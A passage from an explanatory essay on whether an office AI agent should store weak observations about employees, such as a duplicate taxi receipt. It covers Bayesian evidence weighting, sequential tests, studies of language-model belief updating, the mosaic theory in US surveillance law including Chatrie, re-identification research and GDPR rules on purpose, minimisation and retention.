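If five duplicates all come from one faulty scanner, the last four tell us almost nothing new, and the combined ratio stays near 3 instead of reaching 243. Between full independence and full dependence, statisticians have a useful formula for averaging measurements whose errors follow a normal distribution. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then k measurements are worth

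k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five measurements are worth about 1.7. Receipts are not measurements of this kind, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how quickly overlap uses up the apparent strength of a long file.

An agent's memory can also store one event several times. The taxi receipt may appear as an episode, an extracted fact and part of a summary. A reader who treats these as three separate observations gets a ratio of 27 instead of 3. As with the sealed forms, the agent can prevent this by attaching the receipt number to every entry and counting each number once.

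People make this mistake too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a decision-maker who treats their own information and an AI's as independent when the two overlap, and so counts the shared part twice. A finance manager who noticed the duplicate in the expense file might feel that their suspicion was confirmed when they read the agent's note about it.

### Uneven watching

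The more closely the agent watches someone, the more odd observations it will make. Suppose the agent examines twice as many of one honest employee's receipts, so that it finds something odd in 4% of weeks instead of 2%. That employee's chance of reaching five odd weeks in a year rises from 0.3% to 4.9%, about fifteen times as high. The agent may also cause this imbalance. If it stores an instruction to check this employee's claims for duplicates, it would find more duplicates, which would then seem to justify the instruction.

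Adding up weak observations may harm conscientious people most. Green and colleagues point out that a nurse who checks patients more often will notice deaths sooner, so more deaths fall within that nurse's shifts. They think this helps explain the apparent excess of deaths on de Berk's shifts. Similarly, a salesperson who travels constantly and files every claim on time gives the agent more receipts to find fault with than a colleague who files twice a year. The agent should therefore count oddities per receipt examined and use the same sampling rule for everyone.

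### Searching many people for any pattern

Only about 0.3% of honest employees have five or more odd weeks, but the company has 9,990 honest employees, so that is still about 32 people. Concluding that an employee with five or more odd weeks is 99.7% likely to be guilty would confuse the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. Bayes' rule accounts for the large number of honest employees through the prior odds, as long as the company uses a realistic figure for how common cheating is.

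Accounting for prior odds doesn't correct for an agent's search through many possible patterns. Suppose the agent looks for twenty unrelated kinds of oddity, each as common among honest staff as the odd receipts. About 620 honest employees would show at least one kind five or more times. An agent told only to find insights in a scheduled review of old sessions runs this risk and doesn't record how many patterns it tried. The company can reduce the risk by choosing the pattern in advance. If the agent finds one by searching, the company can leave out the claims that suggested it and test the pattern on the following months' claims.

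### Running scores

A company that wants to add up evidence can keep a running total instead of all the observations. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which processes evidence as it arrives and stops as soon as there is enough. It uses logarithms to turn the multiplication of ratios into addition. In the employee example, each odd week adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the total, and each quiet week subtracts about 0.04.

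The tester first chooses two error rates, α for flagging an honest person and β for missing a cheat. They determine two limits:

upper limit = log((1 − β)/α)

lower limit = log(β/(1 − α))

The test ends with a verdict of guilty if the total reaches the upper limit, or innocent if it reaches the lower limit. Otherwise, it continues. With α at 0.1% and β at 10%, the limits are 6.80 and −2.30. Even at these rates, in a company with 10 cheats among 10,000 employees, the test would flag about 10 honest people along with 9 cheats.

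Reaching a decision would also take a long time. A cheat's total rises by only 0.027 in an average week, so a decision would take more than four working years on average for a cheat and more than two for an honest employee. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, so the delay comes from the weakness of the evidence. A company that expects minor oddities to reveal a cheat within a few months probably needs better evidence rather than to keep observations for longer.

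Wald's test also assumes that the employee was either honest or cheating throughout. The cumulative-sum rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is designed to detect a change:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + log likelihood ratio of observation n)

The score S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so years of good conduct don't build up credit that could later hide fraud. An alarm sounds when S passes a chosen threshold. The rule is also designed to let old suspicion fade. The duplicate in May raises the employee's score to 1.10, and 27 quiet weeks bring it back to zero, as if the agent had never seen the receipt.

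Someone who submits an odd receipt every six months will hardly move the score, because the quiet weeks cancel almost all of each increase. The score should barely move in this case, because the person's rate of odd receipts is about midway between the honest and cheating rates, so the evidence favors neither explanation.

Both methods need only one number per person and fixed rules for updating it. Unlike a private count, that number is linked to a named employee.

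Statisticians have tested these methods on the records of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a score comparing his patients' deaths with the number expected could in theory have raised an alarm at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest, but nobody had the mortality data. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) found that the alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and on whose death rate was used for comparison.

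A team at Imperial College London then applied cumulative-sum charts to data from 1993 to 1999 on 1,009 family doctors. Twelve, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold. Many of the other eleven doctors' patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the high death rates. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore treat an alarm as a reason to look for explanations, starting with errors in the data and differences between patients.

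The company could audit a random sample of claims to learn how often honest staff submit odd receipts, but it knows of few confirmed cheats and can only guess how often cheats do. If cheats submitted an odd receipt in 3% of weeks, each receipt would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a score that added log 3 for each one would overstate the evidence.

### What a bare score leaves out

An alarm should lead to a search for explanations, but a score doesn't contain any. A reviewer who sees 4.6 beside an employee's name can't tell whether it came from five taxi fares, one faulty scanner, or a clerk's misreading of dates. The employee can't respond to the score either, though they could explain a particular receipt or show that the firm sent it twice.

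A bare score is also hard to correct. Suppose the May duplicate raises the score to 1.10, eight quiet weeks lower it to 0.77, and another odd receipt in July raises it to 1.86. Then the taxi firm's apology for the May receipt arrives. Subtracting 1.10 would leave 0.77, but the correct score is 1.10, because without the May receipt the score would have stayed at zero until July. The company can get the correct score only by recalculating from the dated observations. It must also recalculate if it learns that odd receipts are more common among honest staff than it had assumed.

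For expenses, a reasonable compromise is for the agent to store the score, the number of weeks checked and the receipt numbers that raised the score. The receipts remain in the expense files, so a reviewer can open them and ask the employee about each one. When the apology arrives, the agent can mark that receipt as explained and recalculate. A remark in an unrecorded call leaves no document to refer to, so if the agent keeps only the score, no one at the company can check the suspicion.

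### How well language models weigh evidence

A short program can easily do the arithmetic, but an office agent will often weigh its notes in ordinary language. Researchers have begun to measure how well models do this.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented classification problem with eight possible answers, stated all the relevant probabilities, and revealed up to six experimental results. They compared each model's stated beliefs with the exact answer from Bayes' rule. The models updated badly when they answered immediately, but came close to the exact answer when they could reason before answering. On a harder version with no neat formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could only reason, but matched the ideal reasoner once it could run code.

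The same study found a problem for agents whose notes span several sessions. It tested whether models' probabilities for related events obeyed simple rules, such as adding up to 1. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke these rules in 10% of scenarios. When each question came in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule failed in more than half of scenarios. An agent that writes "probably honest" in one session and "probable fraud" in the next may be showing this inconsistency rather than responding to new evidence.

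Larger model size helps with updating on evidence, but not reliably. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) found that larger models updated their beliefs more coherently. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) showed seven older open models a series of 100 coin flips, one at a time, and compared their predictions with the correct ones. Smaller models often changed their predictions too little, while larger ones often became too confident that the coin would land on one side.

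Models can also neglect the prior odds. In a diagnostic example in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model had a strong prior belief, but its stated probability fell to 0.51 after it read new evidence. Bayes' rule gave 0.74 for the same prior and evidence. An agent that reviewed the expense files as if guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start would give the employee with five odd weeks a 97% probability of guilt instead of 4%.

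Models also make errors when evidence overlaps. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models believe false claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three identical copies, and all of them after three differently worded reports. It responded to a note explaining that the copies came from a single source, but two smaller models ignored the note. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found a related error in medicine, where models gave too much weight to several papers from the same clinical trial. Memory systems reword an event each time they summarise it, so one taxi receipt could realistically produce three differently worded entries that a model may treat as independent evidence.

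Telling the model to count each source once is not always the right fix. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on 2,976 small puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that gave three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. Reports from the same source ranged from fully independent to exact copies, and the prompt stated how dependent they were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both with some reasoning, came very close to the exact answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off, gave three exact copies as much weight as 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, gave the reports too little weight.

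The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every puzzle and discarded good evidence, which typically put their answers about 21 percentage points off. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. A company would do better to record where each observation came from than to rely on a blanket instruction. It should also be wary of letting a cheap model that doesn't reason weigh the evidence.

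In all these puzzles the researchers either supplied the probabilities or used very simple evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested the harder skill of judging how much a real finding should change a belief. They asked models whether a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a drug raises the activity of a certain gene, and revealed up to 16 related results one by one. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the true one higher about three times in four. But their stated probabilities scored no better than always answering 50%, and their updates were on average larger than the evidence justified.

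Training on similar cases largely fixed this in a smaller model. But Igoe and colleagues had 32,000 training cases with known answers in each of three fields, and a company with ten cheats has nothing comparable.

None of these experiments has a model watch a person for months, decide what to store, and later judge that person from its own notes, as the office agent does. Researchers could build such a test from the employee example. They would generate claims for invented employees at the stated rates, run the agent through 50 weekly sessions with its own memory, and then ask it how likely each employee is to be a cheat. For someone with five odd weeks, the right answer is about 4%. If the agent had saved only the odd weeks, it would get 20% even with perfect arithmetic, so researchers would have to check what it stored as well as what it concluded.

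## Whether a collection intrudes more than its parts

A file of weak observations can be poor evidence that an employee cheats and still reveal a lot about how they live. Five odd receipts leave the probability of guilt below 4%, but they also give five dates, five places and perhaps the name of a restaurant. According to the mosaic theory, a collection of individually harmless facts can reveal more, and so intrude more, than the same facts taken one by one. If the theory is right, the office agent can't decide whether to keep its note about the duplicate taxi receipt just by asking whether that one note would do any harm.

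The theory combines a factual claim, that facts reveal more together than separately, with a legal claim, that courts should therefore judge a collection as a whole. American courts developed the legal claim over about fifty years, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has put its future in doubt.

### From state secrets to private lives

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued US intelligence officials for spying on them. The government refused to say whether the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, which left the protesters unable to prove their case. The court compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of seemingly harmless pieces of information, and accepted that even a yes or no about one protester might help a foreign analyst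 work out what the agency could intercept.

Governments went on using this argument to withhold documents. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, considered the theory essentially sound but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. An operator could do the same with an agent's notes. The argument could seem to justify keeping everything, because any taxi receipt might complete a pattern of fraud, or deleting everything, because any receipt might complete a dossier. It is useful only if the operator can say what the notes would reveal together.

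The same appeals court applied the theory to police surveillance in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Officers had attached a GPS device to a car used by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner suspected of dealing in cocaine, and recorded its movements for four weeks. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to conduct one. But in *United States v. Knotts* (1983) the Supreme Court had held that using a radio beeper to follow a car was not a search, because anyone could see the car on the road. The appeals court answered that although a stranger might see one of Jones's trips, nobody would see all of them. A month of trips shows what someone does repeatedly, what they never do, and what they do in combination. A visit to a gynaecologist reveals little by itself, but suggests a pregnancy if a visit to a baby shop follows.

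All nine Supreme Court justices agreed in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that the police had carried out a search. The majority relied on the fact that police had physically attached a GPS tracker to the car, but five justices, in two separate opinions, objected to the tracking itself. Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, thought brief tracking was acceptable but four weeks was too long, because police had rarely had the resources to follow anyone for that long. Sonia Sotomayor, writing alone, warned that even brief monitoring can reveal someone's family, political, religious and sexual ties.

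*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to mobile phones. Police investigating a series of robberies obtained records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, which located him 101 times a day on average. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether a shorter period would be.

In 2020, Baltimore police tested a system in which planes photographed about 90% of the city every second in daylight and a contractor stored the pictures for 45 days. Each person appeared as an unrecognisable dot, but officers could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house and combine the route with other records to identify the person. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled eight to seven that police needed a warrant to use the pictures.

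The reasoning in these rulings protects people against large collections but can leave them unprotected against small ones. In 2024 a panel of the court that had decided the Baltimore case considered two hours of Okello Chatrie's phone location data. In a passage quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the panel cited *Maynard* and the Baltimore ruling to argue that one trip in isolation doesn't reveal a person's habits. It concluded that the police had not carried out a search.

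### Two hours of location data

Chatrie's case began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage suggested he had been talking on a phone, but the police couldn't identify him, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about every phone near a given place at a given time.

The data came from Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had switched on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Google answered the warrant in three steps:

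1. It gave the police nameless data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery.
2. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google supplied their names. Chatrie was one.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search. Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, and four other justices joined it. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning.

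The government had argued that two hours was too short to reveal much about anyone's life. Kagan took up Sotomayor's point from 2012 and listed single trips that most people would consider private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a separate opinion that the data in Chatrie's case showed three of the nine users' journeys to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

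Kagan also rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only when an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In the Court's most important wiretapping case, from 1967, the police recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. Police can't know in advance what they will find, so they need to know before they begin whether they are conducting a search.

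Kagan's third argument was that the two hours of data came from Google's continuous record of its users' movements, and the police could choose any part of that record with hindsight. She thought this made the short period a convenience for the police and hardly a limit on their power. She added that a grace period would raise questions nobody could answer, such as whether officers could request six hours of data, wait half an hour, and request six more.

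The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The majority refused to apply it because Google had repeatedly urged people to switch on Location History without explaining how often or how precisely it would record their location, and because almost everything people do on a smartphone involves giving data to some company.

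The ruling may not help Chatrie. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Even if it wasn't, the evidence will probably remain admissible because the police relied on the warrant in good faith, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

Alito dissented. He thought that two hours of data was far less than the complete record that troubled the Court in *Carpenter*, that the search centred on a public place, and that Chatrie chose to use the service. He also argued that the majority had replaced one difficult line with another. Bank records can show that someone has paid a psychiatrist or donated to a church, yet police can still obtain them without a warrant. Amy Coney Barrett joined most of this reasoning. She wrote that she accepted *Carpenter* but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public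 movements. Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have taken the case. Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but asked why two hours of digital tracking should be a search when an officer could tail someone for two hours without a warrant. He would have protected the data as Chatrie's property.

### Whether the mosaic theory survives

*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the US law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. If two hours of location data is enough to count as a search, a court need not ask whether two days or two weeks would be. This seems right for phone location records.

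On another reading, the Court kept the theory's concern and widened the protection to cover single points as well as collections. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision narrow and incremental because it mainly removes the time limit from *Carpenter*. Kagan's argument about the archive supports this reading. She protected a small extract partly because the police could have taken any other extract from the same store. The size of the collection still matters in that argument, but the measure is now how much the police can reach instead of how much they took.

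In Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), law professor Matthew Tokson welcomes the result but thinks the Court went too far in dismissing duration. He agrees that the length of an extract is irrelevant when police can search everyone's past. But an officer may lawfully photograph a house from the pavement, while watching the same house for months with a hidden camera may well be a search, and a court that ignores duration must treat the two alike.

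Courts have since had to decide how *Chatrie* applies to cameras that photograph the number plates of passing cars. In September 2026, a federal court in California found no search where police had obtained four photographs from each of two cities' cameras (Orin Kerr, *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"*, Reason, 2026). The judge reasoned that officers could not reconstruct the driver's complete route from so few pictures. Three weeks later, a federal judge in Oklahoma threw out drug evidence because a sheriff's deputy had looked up 50 sightings of a woman's car in several states over about a month. According to *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* (Smalley, 2026), the judge relied heavily on *Chatrie* but still objected to tracking over "an extended period of time".

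| Case | What the police obtained | Extent | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Beeper signals from a car | Hours | No |
| *Maynard* (2010), *Jones* (2012) | GPS record of a car | Four weeks | Yes |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone-mast records | Seven days or more | Yes |
| Baltimore (2021) | Aerial photographs of a city | 45-day archive | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Phone location data | Two hours | Yes |
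| California cameras (2026) | Number-plate photographs | Four from each of two cities | No |
| Oklahoma cameras (2026) | Number-plate sightings | 50 in about a month | Yes |

The two camera rulings come from trial courts and don't bind other judges, but they suggest that the mosaic theory still applies where a single observation is not protected. Anyone may look at a number plate, so judges still have to ask how many sightings are too many. Similarly, the office agent has permission to open the expense files, so seeing one receipt is not an intrusion, and any objection must concern what the agent stores and combines.

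### Kerr's objections

In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), Kerr named and criticised the theory's use in privacy law. He explains that before *Jones*, courts had judged each step of an investigation separately. Judging the steps together raises questions about when a mosaic begins, which steps belong to it, and how long it may grow.

*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), submitted to the Supreme Court in Chatrie's case, argued that fifteen years of experience had shown that courts could not apply the theory coherently. Kerr supported the government's view that no search had taken place, but urged the Court not to rely on the short period the data covered. The Court rejected the distinction between short and long periods, partly because of the same practical problems, but ruled against the government.

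Deciding when a mosaic begins is especially awkward for an agent. Suppose the company decides that three linked observations about one employee make a dossier. The agent writes one note in May, one in July and one in September. The September note completes the dossier but is no more revealing than the May note. When the agent wrote the May note, it couldn't have known whether others would follow. A test that depends on the whole collection therefore works badly as a rule for writing notes. It works better as a rule for linking and retrieving them, because the system can count the notes about one person before it shows them together.

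Deciding which observations to group is no easier. A court might have to decide whether to add number-plate photographs to phone records, or one police force's data to another's. The agent that prepares travel budgets may hold one harmless note about an employee and the payroll agent another, while the log holds both. A company could count notes across all its memory stores using coded labels like Callisto's, which carry the same risk if someone steals the key.

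Kerr's third question is how long is too long. He objects that if the limit is a week, police can request six days and 23 hours of records, and then do it again. A company can avoid this by counting everything from the previous twelve months, however many sessions it came from. Merging notes creates another loophole, since a summary written in September may look new even though it describes a receipt from March. Each merged note should therefore carry the date of its oldest part.

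Kerr's deepest objection is that how much a new fact intrudes depends on what the reader already knows. A note that an employee took a taxi at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday means little to an auditor but may mean a lot to a manager who remembers that the employee called in sick that day. An agent can't foresee everything that future readers will know. Limiting who can read the note helps, because it makes the readers' knowledge easier to predict.

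Defenders of the theory can answer that every approach needs a line somewhere, as Alito pointed out in *Chatrie*. They can add that uncertainty in the middle doesn't make the extremes unclear, as Tokson's example of the photograph and the hidden camera shows. In *Jones*, Alito wrote that police who are unsure about a borderline case can get a warrant, and an unsure agent could similarly seal the note instead of writing it to readable memory. A company also has more freedom than a court, which must justify a seven-day limit from the Constitution. The company can choose a limit of three notes in twelve months because the number is workable, and change it if it proves wrong.

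Kagan's reasoning about the archive suggests that in May, when the agent can't predict how many notes will follow, it can judge by the kind of store it is writing to. If the store is permanent and anyone in management can search it by name, the first note is already part of a collection that will grow, and the agent should treat it that way. If the note goes into a separate file that expires after a year and nobody can search by name, the agent has much less reason to worry about later notes.

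Another of Kerr's arguments favours sealed storage. He argues that a computer scanning a database for matches doesn't search the records that fail to match, because nobody learns anything from them. He compares the scan to trying a key in a lock. This reasoning applies to software that compares coded labels to find duplicate receipts, but not to a language model that reads every note for suspicious patterns, because the model can draw conclusions from notes that match nothing and may store those conclusions.

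### What the doctrine leaves out

None of these cases directly limits a private company. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it would apply if a US government agency used an AI agent to monitor its staff, although courts give public employers some latitude in workplace searches. A private employer can build the same collection without conducting a "search" in the constitutional sense. European limits on profiling do apply to private companies.

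The amendment would probably give the employee little protection even if the police asked the company for the agent's notes. The majority in *Chatrie* stressed that people use Location History as a personal journal and regard it as their own. The note about the taxi receipt is the company's own record about someone else, so it resembles the bank records that police can still obtain without a warrant.

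If facts reveal more when joined than when separate, they do so whether the police or an employer joins them. For example, a stranger learns almost nothing from one photograph of a car on a public road, but Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, notes numerous reports of police officers using number-plate camera systems to stalk women. More than 80 US cities have cancelled or declined to renew their contracts for the cameras.

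### How few facts identify a person

Simple arithmetic explains much of the effect. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and a note contains several facts that are each true of one employee in ten. If the facts are independent, the number of employees who fit all of them is

employees who fit = 2,000 × (1/10)ᵏ

where k is the number of facts. One fact leaves 200 people, two leave 20, and three leave two. Facts that overlap narrow the field more slowly. If nearly everyone in sales travelled in March, for instance, "works in sales" and "travelled in March" together reveal little more than the first fact alone.

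People's movements are so distinctive that a few recorded points can single a person out. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with each record giving the hour and the nearest phone mast. Four randomly chosen points singled out 95% of the people, and two points singled out more than half. Four points can narrow 1.5 million people to one only if each point cuts the number of candidates by a factor of about 35 on average.

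Purchases are almost as distinctive. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), de Montjoye and other colleagues examined three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people and found that the shop and date of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. An expense file is largely a list of purchases with places and dates. But to put a name to a record, an intruder also needs to know where a named person was on some of those occasions, which coworkers often do.

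Collections also support conclusions about things that don't appear in any single record. For *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell collected records of calls and texts, but not their content, from more than 800 volunteers. One volunteer had received a long call from a cardiology department, exchanged short calls with a laboratory and a pharmacy, and phoned a reporting line for a heart monitor. A call to a pharmacy alone would not have suggested an irregular heartbeat, but the researchers inferred one from the calls together and confirmed it from public sources.

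Until recently, a person had to do this piecing together, which was slow and expensive. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had language models infer details such as location, age, income and occupation from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Some clues were enough on their own to suggest an answer, such as a remark about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre closely associated with Melbourne. This supports Sotomayor's point that a single observation may already be intrusive.

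*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond guessing attributes to matching identities. Its system used a language model to extract identifying details from someone's posts, searched for similar profiles using embeddings, and had the model compare the best candidates. In one test, it tried to match users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn pages. Across the tests, the system found up to 68% of the true matches with 90% of its proposed matches correct, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

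To measure the effect of adding facts, the researchers tried to match separate sets of Reddit comments about films to the people who had written them, again with 90% of proposed matches correct. They matched about 3% of users who had discussed one film in both sets, 8% of those who had discussed five to nine, and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more. This is strong evidence that harmless facts become identifying as they accumulate, though the last group may include people who had discussed far more than ten films. The LinkedIn test probably overstates the risk for careful people, because it used forum members who had openly linked to their LinkedIn pages, even though the researchers hid those links from the system.

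These experiments used records of people's own calls, purchases and posts, whereas an office agent writes notes about others. Its notes may contain less personal detail, but anyone trying to identify an employee from them has only a few thousand candidates and may also have a staff directory and a travel calendar. Removing the name from a note about the taxi receipt therefore gives limited protection. Keeping only the receipt number would protect the employee better, because a reader without access to the expense files could learn almost nothing about the employee from it.

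## What data protection law requires

A stranger could not identify the employee from a note that holds only a receipt number, but the company can by looking the number up. The note is therefore personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which covers any information about someone whom the holder can identify. Personal data includes opinions as well as facts. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, the agent's comments questioning the duplicate taxi receipt are the employee's personal data.

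The company is the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the data. It must be able to prove that it follows the rules. A firm that hosts the agent is usually a processor, which may handle the data only on the company's instructions. The agent has no legal duties, so the company is responsible for whatever the agent records.

### Whether "it may matter later" is a purpose

Article 5 allows a company to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and forbids later uses incompatible with them. The employee submitted the receipt to get a fare back, and checking that nobody claims the same fare twice is an ordinary part of refunding expenses. A purpose such as "find employees who submit the same receipt more than once within twelve months" would probably meet this requirement, because the company can use it to decide which notes it needs and staff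 can see from it what to expect.

The GDPR requires personal data to be collected for a specified purpose, and "it may matter later" is too vague to be one. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the EU's national data protection authorities said that "future research" and "IT-security purposes" are usually too vague without more detail. Keeping whatever might prove useful is vaguer still, because it covers every receipt, email and remark the agent reads. The opinion interpreted the law that the GDPR replaced, but the wording on this point has hardly changed.

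The agent found the duplicate while drawing up a travel budget, not while checking expenses. AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, points out that using an agent is never a purpose in itself, so the company must justify each task separately. Article 6 lists what the company must weigh before reusing data for a new purpose: the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Passing the duplicate to whoever checks expenses looks compatible with the original purpose, but using it to decide on a company credit card is harder to defend. Since encryption counts in the company's favour, a sealed note has a modest legal advantage over a readable one.

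### How much, and for how long

Data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires, and storage limitation restricts how long the company may keep that data in identifiable form. The AEPD illustrates minimisation with an agent that needs to find out whether an employee is invited to an event. The agent could download the whole guest list and process every guest's data, or it could ask the organiser about that one employee.

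The most important ruling on minimisation is *Schrems v Meta* (2024), in which the Court of Justice held that a company may not target advertising by combining and analysing all the personal data it obtains "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data". Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, saw Facebook advertisements aimed at gay people, although he had not mentioned his sexuality on his profile. Meta, which owns Facebook, had collected data about his activity on other websites and apps. Schrems had spoken about his sexuality at a public panel discussion, but the court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexuality gathered elsewhere.

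An agent that indefinitely stored every oddity it noticed about staff would have both faults the court identified. But the ruling concerned advertising, and preventing fraud is a stronger reason to keep data. The court also left national judges to decide how long is too long. The ruling is therefore good authority against keeping everything indefinitely, but it gives little help in choosing between six months and two years.

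In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could not keep entries copied from a public register for longer than the register did. The entries recorded that a court had released a bankrupt person from their remaining debts. The register showed them for six months, but SCHUFA kept them for three years. No legislature has set a comparable period for sub-threshold observations such as a duplicate taxi fare.

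Limits on storage time also apply to copies. In *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian internet provider copied customer data into a test database after a server fault and failed to delete it. A hacker found the copy about a year and a half later. The court accepted that making the copy could be compatible with the original purpose, but held that the provider could not keep it once the testing and repairs were finished. An agent's session transcripts and summaries are copies of this kind. CIANum and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, warn in their joint note that scattered memories make storage periods harder to control.

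These limits don't apply to a noisy count if nobody can identify a person from it, because the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. The coin-toss scheme for private counting is less certain to qualify as anonymous, because each employee's digit is still some evidence of whether they filed a duplicate.

Article 5 also requires data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The note "One receipt appears in two claims" stays true after the taxi firm apologises for sending the receipt twice, but it becomes misleading if the company uses it to judge the employee's honesty. Under Article 16, the employee can have an incomplete record completed, for instance with a statement explaining the firm's mistake.

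### A legal basis for the note

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases listed in Article 6. Consent rarely works between employer and employee, because staff can't easily refuse. The most likely basis is the company's legitimate interests. The AEPD explains that the company must identify the interest clearly, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

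Preventing fraud counts as a legitimate interest, so a note about the receipt passes the first test. It may fail the second, because it is hard to call necessary if the company could check its expense files once a year instead. The company has a stronger case that it needs to note a suspicious remark in an unrecorded call, but such a note is also the hardest to check or answer, which counts against it in the final balancing test.

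European human rights law offers some guidance on that balance. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras trained on supermarket tills, where losses had reached about €25,000 a month. It added that the "slightest suspicion" of theft would not generally justify covert filming. The case for keeping a hidden file about €38 is therefore weak to begin with, even though a note intrudes less than a camera.

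Member states may add rules for employment. Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets an employer process an employee's data to detect a crime only if documented facts give reason to suspect that employee. One unexplained duplicate may not be enough. The employer must also record the suspicion before investigating, and keeping that record is a form of retention.

Article 10 adds a stricter rule for data on criminal convictions and offences. A private company may process such data only where EU or national law authorises this and provides suitable safeguards. It is less clear whether the rule covers a bare suspicion. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice applied the protection to information about criminal proceedings whether or not they established an offence, and British law expressly includes alleged offences. Nobody has opened proceedings against the employee,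 and "one receipt in two claims" only describes paperwork. If the agent instead writes "suspected expense fraud" beside the employee's name, it alleges a crime, and the company may need a specific law permitting the note.

Article 9 could also apply to the address on the receipt. It gives special protection to data on health, politics, religion, trade union membership and sexuality. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about naming a partner in a declaration of interests, the Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data from which someone could infer such things. If the taxi stopped at a cancer clinic, the company would need both a legal basis and one of Article 9's exceptions, which do not include legitimate interests. The agent can avoid the problem by leaving the destination out of its note.

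### What the employee can demand

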